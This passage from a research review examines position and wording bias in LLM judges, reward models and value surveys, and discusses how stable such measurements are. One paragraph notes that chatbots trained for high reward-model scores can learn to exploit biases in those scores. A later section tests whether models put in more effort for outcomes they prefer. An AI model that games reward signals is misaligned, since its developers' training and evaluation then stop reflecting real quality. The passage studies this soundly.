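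Model judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Graduate-level researchers also found these comparisons harder, taking 10.4 minutes per pair compared with 7.3 on the easy set. Human judges contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

A higher inconsistency rate when the candidates are close fits satisficing, but a fixed bias towards one slot would also produce it. The evidence would support satisficing only if the order term itself were larger for close candidates, and an inconsistency rate can't establish that.

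Norman and colleagues' comparison of MT-Bench with JudgeBench comes closer to Krosnick's full prediction that difficulty should matter most for weaker respondents. The average inconsistency rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, the harder set. The rate for GPT-4o-mini, one of the least accurate judges on JudgeBench, tripled from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the rate for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate, fell by about 40%.

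This resembles the pattern that Holbrook and colleagues found in telephone polls, but a position bias of constant strength could also explain the judges' results. A judge that can solve the problems will see a large difference in quality between a right answer and a wrong one, perhaps larger than between two acceptable chatbot replies, while a judge that can't solve them may see little difference. JudgeBench would then contain fewer close pairs for Opus and more for GPT-4o-mini.

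Tampered ML has both close and difficult pairs. Ebadian and colleagues reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers, then made a second version of each with one planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison or leaked test data. The median proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed only 2% of the text. Judges saw 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to choose the sounder design. Based on a sample checked by human reviewers, the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

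Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in about 66% of single presentations of these pairs, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs (47%), it was right in exactly one order. On JudgeBench, its inconsistency rate was 2.2%. The researchers had removed proposal pairs that some models found easy, which probably increases the contrast, but a judge that looks almost free of position bias on one benchmark can still show a great deal on another.

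### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

More accurate judges usually contradict themselves less. In Norman and colleagues' consistency test on JudgeBench, the three judges with accuracy above 90% had inconsistency rates of 2% to 9%, while the four below 70% had rates of 20% to 38%. This link is partly arithmetic, because on a question with one correct answer, a judge that picks a different answer when the order is swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. A 38% inconsistency rate therefore limits a judge's average accuracy over both orders to 81%. GPT-4o-mini scored 68%, so it also got many pairs wrong in both orders.

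The link between ability and position bias is weaker on the tampered proposals. Haiku 4.5 was right in only one order on 30% of pairs, far fewer than Opus 4.6, although Opus scored higher on JudgeBench (96% to 83%). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were right in only one order on about 14%. Ability generally reduces position bias, but it doesn't predict which of two judges will be more biased on a particular task. A judge can also give the same verdict in both orders by being wrong both times.

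Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of more reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning helped only slightly, while asking the judge to write its own criteria first reduced inconsistency by about 16%. They think that judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, which more thinking about each pair would not necessarily fix.

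Ebadian and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on 1,000 pairs. In every model, more reasoning raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders, with smaller gains at the higher settings. This result is more favorable to the effort explanation, but the share can rise either because the judge contradicts itself less or because it makes fewer consistent mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to report the four swap outcomes at each setting. Opus 4.6 showed 47% inconsistency at its maximum reasoning setting, so extensive reasoning does not guarantee a stable verdict.

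### Right in only one order

The best evidence on satisficing in judges comes from the explanations they gave when they chose the sound proposal in only one order, which was often the order that put it first. In the simplest satisficing account, the judge found the first proposal acceptable and did not properly examine the second. Such a judge would be right by luck and unable to say what was wrong with the other proposal.

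Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 8,781 such cases from 19 models. They gave another model, Opus 4.7, the judge's reasoning from the successful order and a description of the planted flaw. To count as an exact match, the reasoning had to identify the altered part of the experiment, what had changed, and why the change was harmful. It did so in 85.5% of cases. In another 14.4%, it criticised the right part for a different reason, and in eight cases (0.1%) it found no flaw. For Opus 4.6, the share of exact matches was 92%.

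When the sound proposal came first, the judge had to read the second proposal to describe its flaw, so it is unlikely to have stopped reading early. The audit relied on a model, but two other models each rechecked 80 of the exact matches and agreed with 79 and 73 of them. The small edits may have helped the judge find the flaw, since almost any careful comparison leads to the altered passage, but explaining why the change is harmful takes more than noticing it.

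A judge that could recognise the flaw still chose the flawed proposal when it came first. The audit didn't cover the reasoning from the order in which the judge failed, but Ebadian and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong. In one example, a model called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag, then praised the same exclusion when the proposals were swapped. They have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed proposal distorts how the judge then assesses the sound one.

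Krosnick's weak satisficing, which allows for biased consideration of the options, could still fit this result. A judge might settle on the first proposal and then read the second mainly to find faults. It would be right whenever the second proposal was the flawed one and wrong whenever the first was, which is the pattern in most of these cases. But such a judge isn't saving much effort, since it reads everything and writes out an argument, so "confirmation bias" would be a better name for this behavior.

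The length of the reasoning does not settle the matter either. Among pairs that a judge got right in both orders, several models, especially the Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. So these judges did not put less work into the order in which they were more likely to fail. But this comparison leaves out the failures. The extra reasoning may have led to the correct judgments, and the judges may have failed on other pairs because they stopped too soon. Comparing the length of reasoning on successes and failures in the same order would help show whether that happened.

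Krosnick and Alwin proposed instructing survey respondents to concentrate. Ebadian and colleagues also tried something close to this, telling judges that one proposal contained a deliberate flaw. On 896 hard pairs, this raised the share that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right in both orders. The warning may have made the judges search more thoroughly, but it also told them what to look for, so it isn't a pure test of effort.

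### Predicting and removing the bias from inside

A judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing, contain some information about whether swapping the candidates will change its verdict. Shaik and colleagues recorded these activations just before the first verdict on each of 534 JudgeBench pairs, then trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the swap would change that verdict.

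The classifier's score is how often it gave a higher risk to a pair that flipped than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on pairs it had not seen. A rival predictor used the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities behind the judge's verdict, the lengths of the answers and the slot the judge chose. It scored between 0.51 and 0.78 and did worse than the classifier for every judge. The classifier also worked on MT-Bench when trained only on JudgeBench, scoring between 0.69 and 0.85.

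This could eventually save money, because developers could swap only the risky pairs, although Shaik and colleagues did not test such a policy. The classifier's score doesn't provide the internal measure of effort that the satisficing account lacks. The researchers trained the classifier on the flips themselves, so using its score to explain them would be circular. They also note that the judge may not use the information the classifier finds.

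Position bias also appears in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to produce answers with high scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five and found that their scores could depend on the order of the options in both multiple-choice questions and free-form text. They class this as one of the simpler biases, because a linear correction can reduce it. They average the activations for two contrasting sets of examples and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length one. Then they remove that direction from each new activation h before the model computes its score:

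corrected activation = h − (p · h) p

The correction did not significantly reduce accuracy on a general test of reward models. It also removes at least some of the bias without giving the model extra time to compare the options. Removing a bias doesn't show where it came from, which is also true of Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning. But Fein and colleagues point to reward models as one possible source of position bias in chatbots, because a chatbot trained for high scores can learn to exploit biases in the scores. If so, some judges may have learned their position bias from the reward models used to train them.

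## Which value and preference measurements survive reordering and relabelling

Suppose a model supports three policies 70%, 55% and 30% of the time when "support" is listed first, and 60%, 45% and 20% of the time when "oppose" is listed first. Every figure drops ten points, and the model no longer supports the second policy most of the time. But the ranking of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same.

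Whether a result survives reordering and relabelling depends on what the researcher measured, so levels of support, rankings, distances between models and trade-off rates each need their own test. Researchers should set the threshold for stability before they collect the data, because almost any result looks stable by some standard. The field has no agreed thresholds, so any choice is a judgment about how much error is acceptable for a given claim.

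A measurement should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the shift falls inside the limit. The lack of a significant order effect is not enough, since a small enough study would rarely find one. Most studies also only reverse the list, which leaves position and label effects mixed together. Debevc and colleagues varied position and label independently, and a political lean survived in the larger models they tested.

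### Levels of support

A level is the share of answers that favour an option, or the average rating on a scale. Researchers can test a level by comparing its value in one order with its value in the other. If they want to interpret differences of ten percentage points, a shift of five points between orders is a reasonable limit.

The models in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* do not come close to meeting that limit. In the study, Phi-3-mini answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of each of ten groups. After answers were converted to a common 0–1 scale, the model averaged 0.48 as a liberal with the original response scale and 0.26 with the reversed one. As a conservative, it averaged 0.44 and 0.27. Reversing the scale moved the average answer at least four times as far as switching between these two personas did.

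These averages mix questions on many topics, so the 0.04 gap between the personas does not measure political difference. But a shift of about 0.20 would obscure most of the differences researchers want to report. The study handled this shift by reversing the scale for half of the samples.

Balancing the orders removes only the error that order causes. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) had a model write an argument for a given position on a debate topic, then had the same model identify that position on a five-point scale in a separate call. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time. Across the nine models tested, moderate positions were often recovered as strong ones.

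Liu and colleagues tried to correct this exaggeration in GPT-4o-mini by shuffling the options, having the model read the argument five times and averaging the results, but this made no substantial difference. The model may exaggerate when it writes the argument or when it reads it. Either way, a researcher who uses a model to classify free-text answers could overstate the strength of a view, even with balanced options.

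### Rankings of items

To test a ranking, researchers can compute the items' scores separately for each order and correlate the two sets. A correlation of 0.95 is a reasonable pass mark. They should also repeat the questions in the same order, since random noise limits how high the correlation can go.

*JEV versus LLMs* reports a test of this kind on JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV compared 1,402 Americans' explanations of how interest rates are determined, judging which explanation in each of 28,040 pairs showed more knowledge. Scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, close to the 0.999 for repeated requests in the same order, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of the pairs.

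Both figures can be true because most flips happened in close comparisons. The fifth of pairs on which JEV was least confident produced 84% of the flips, and none occurred among the 12,103 pairs on which it was more than 95% confident. A flip between two nearly equal explanations barely changes either score. Most explanations also come first in some pairs and second in others, so part of any preference for one position cancels out.

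Even with a correlation of 0.982, individual items can change rank when the order changes. If the scores and errors are roughly bell-shaped, about half of the explanations near the middle would move by 70 places or more. The ranking is good enough to separate well-informed respondents from poorly informed ones, but not those ranked close together.

JEV was also judging other people's texts, so the result doesn't measure its own values. It does support scoring items from many paired comparisons. Answers to value questions may be less stable, because researchers often write dilemmas to be close, and JEV's verdicts flipped on close pairs.

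Rahman and Salam ranked values, and their main result looks solid. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Nordic answer was also the most common in all seven subject areas, from family to science.

Their evidence that order hardly mattered is weaker than it sounds. They measured position effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1, and called anything below 0.10 negligible. The ten answers scored between 0.051 and 0.088. For each answer, the measure is

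V = √[χ² / (N(k − 1))]

where N is the number of times models chose the answer, k is the number of positions, and χ² measures how far those choices depart from an even spread over the positions. Suppose 19% of an answer's wins came from first place and 9% from each of the other nine places. V would then be exactly 0.10. With ten options, first place can roughly double an answer's chances before V leaves the "negligible" range. Nine of the ten answers did win disproportionately often from first place.

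A more useful check compares a weak answer in its best position with the favourite's overall rate. Models chose the Eastern European answer most often when it was listed first, about 9% of the time. That is below the 10% expected by chance and less than half of the Nordic answer's overall 20.2%, so position can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. The order just below the top is less certain, because models chose the Germanic (12.4%), Sub-Saharan African (11.5%) and Anglo (11.3%) answers at similar rates.

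### Distances between models

One model can be called more liberal than another only if the difference holds in both orders. A reasonable rule is to count the difference only if it has the same sign each time and is at least 0.10 on a 0–1 scale. Won and colleagues used a related rule on their dilemmas, and many disagreements between different companies' models met it.

Models differ in how strongly order affects them, so distances can fail even when the average order effect looks harmless. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* also tested OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3-mini versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts from Reddit communities. The table shows the average answers of four versions, with the midpoint of the two orders in the last column.

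| OpinionGPT version | Original scale | Reversed scale | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| People over 30 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Liberals | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Conservatives | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The versions for women and people over 30 scored well above the other two with the original scale but below them with the reversed scale. The midpoints between each version's two scores are almost the same. Most of the apparent difference between the versions came from how strongly they leaned towards options late in the list.

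*GYROval* tests how stable comparisons between models are. It contains 225 short scenarios (one is a duplicate), each with two legitimate courses of action. The scenarios cover two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: sacred versus secular values, and obedience versus "emancipative" values (personal freedom and equality). A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

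A study of 20 models varied the model's role, the theme, the language and the temperature. The share of secular or emancipative choices changed a lot. It was 57% when models acted as a person's agent and 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour.

The ranking of the models held up better, but how well depended on the change. The table gives the average correlation between rankings. The language and temperature tests covered eleven of the models.

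| What changed | Emancipative values | Secular values |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The figures for theme and role understate the models' stability, because each theme and role had its own scenarios. Even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.80 and 0.56 for role. Still, models in the middle of the ranking moved a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, but T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on emancipative values. The word "robust" in the benchmark's title therefore describes the top and bottom of the ranking better than the middle.

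*GYROval* did not test option order in its main run. An automated check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them (91.5%) that option came second. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role, theme and language, which would give it a very stable but wrong place in the ranking.

A small pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records don't include the models, the number of items or the size of the effects. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to rerun some of the models in both orders, which would be worth doing before anyone relies on the ranking. The second options are also slightly longer and more hedged on average, and swapping the order can't distinguish a preference for longer or more hedged text from a value.

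The direction in which statements are worded can also distort comparisons between models. *GYROval* describes work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Agreement with statements of a trait and agreement with statements of its opposite correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but at between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models. Models that agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree more with the other, so a questionnaire whose statements are all worded in the same direction would mostly rank models by how readily they agree.

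### Trade-off rates

A trade-off rate says how much of one thing a model would give up for another. The usual example is willingness to pay, which researchers calculate from choices between products with different features and prices:

willingness to pay = log-odds a feature adds / log-odds each extra dollar removes

If a sea view adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing a room, and each extra $100 removes 0.2, the view is worth $300.

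In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user. Each model saw 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price and six features, and then the same pairs with the rooms swapped. The researchers took the features and prices from a study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong.

Four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave no usable estimates. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, and when neither price nor features affect the choice, the formula for a feature's value divides roughly zero by zero. In some cases a higher price seemed to make a room more attractive, which gives the feature values the wrong sign.

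A trade-off rate should therefore pass two checks. A higher price must clearly make a room less likely to be chosen in both orders, and the estimates from the two orders should differ by no more than a factor of, say, 1.5. The table gives the estimates for the three larger models in Hong Kong dollars, with the first order before the slash and the swapped order after it.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
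|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

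All three models pass the price check. On the second check, Llama fails for the view, the floor and the minibar, and GPT-4o fails for the view and the floor. Gemini passes for all six features, but its two smartphone estimates differ by a factor of 1.48. A researcher who saw that figure before setting the limit would be tempted to choose a limit that fits it.

Some of these differences may be noise, since each estimate rests on only 240 choices and Reusens and colleagues give no margins of error. The ranking of the features changed less between orders than the amounts did. All three models valued club access most in both orders, and always well above the guests' figure.

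The fitted equations also include an order term. Dividing it by the price effect converts the order bias into Hong Kong dollars. For Llama, being listed first was worth about HK$660 to HK$960, more than a harbour view. For Gemini, it was worth HK$100 to HK$150. GPT-4o had a slight bias towards the second room, worth HK$20 to HK$130.

Gemini's order bias was larger than Llama's in log-odds (2.4 to 2.9, compared with about 2), but it distorted the results less because price and features affected Gemini's choices much more than Llama's.

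Wording affected the more stable estimates more than order did. Shortening the description of club access cut its value roughly in half in all three models. The exchange rates between human lives that Mazeika and colleagues derived are trade-off rates too, so they need the same checks.

### Does a stable measurement predict anything?

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when only irrelevant things change, and valid if it measures what the researcher says it measures. JEV's scores for the interest-rate explanations were highly reliable but matched only about 80% of the judgments that human raters made on a smaller set of pairs. Human raters can't supply correct answers for a model's values, so researchers have to compare measurements of them with what the model does.

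*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* made that comparison with seven models. The models first chose between outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices with Mazeika and colleagues' method and required 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. Every fit passed, and accuracy averaged 94.4%. This is strong evidence of reliability, since one ranking described nearly all of each model's choices.

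The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of each task, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. If the utilities described goals, the models should have written better entries for the outcomes they ranked highly.

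Models did not produce measurably better entries when offered a prize they preferred. Three model-based judges, which did not see the prizes, compared 8,400 pairs of entries in both orders. The entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. Larger differences in utility between the prizes did not improve the result, and neither did letting models reason on the essays.

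This result would mean little if the models always did their best or the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, but the study ruled out both with other prompts. Entries written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it. Entries from a model described as "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against entries from one described as "skilled". Entries written for prizes that funded harmful causes won 40.5% of the time against entries written with no prize, so the models did not simply ignore the consequences.

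The judges tended to prefer longer entries, so part of the effort result may come from length. The instruction to try hard added about 66 words to the incident reports, while a preferred prize added fewer than two words.

The utilities therefore predicted more choices of the same kind, but not effort. This limits claims that models have goals, though less than it may seem, because someone who would rather save pandas than rats might translate a document equally well for either cause. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, and the study didn't include the most capable models available.

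Models' preferences may predict their advice better than their effort on tasks. The paper summarises work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *GYROval*, however, cites two studies in which models' measured values correlated only weakly with their ratings of matching actions or their choices in a donation task. The correlations were mostly 0.3 or lower, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

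In the 1984 American survey, the order of the child qualities changed how popular each was but left the underlying value dimension largely intact. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested whether its simulated groups' answers were related to one another as human answers are. Even with the scale reversed half the time, the pattern of relationships correlated with the human pattern at only 0.16 for personas and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample.

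| Measurement | Evidence | Models tested | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of support | Failed: answers moved by about 0.20 on reversed scales | Phi-3-mini and OpinionGPT | Both are small, and larger models may move less |
| Ranking of items | Mostly survived: scores correlated at 0.982 across orders, and Nordic answers led in every model | JEV; 17 models in Rahman and Salam | JEV ranked other people's texts; one model wrote all the cultural answers, so style may have favoured some of them |
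| Distance between models | Mixed: many clear disagreements survived, but smaller gaps reversed | Nine models in Won and colleagues; OpinionGPT | *GYROval*, with 20 models, kept the option order fixed |
| Trade-off rate | Mixed: the top feature stayed the same, but some amounts changed by a factor of about three | Three larger models; four smaller ones gave no usable estimates | Amounts also depend on how fully the prompt describes a feature |
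| Utility as a predictor of effort | Failed: preferred prizes won 51.2% of comparisons | Seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Utilities may still predict advice or refusals |
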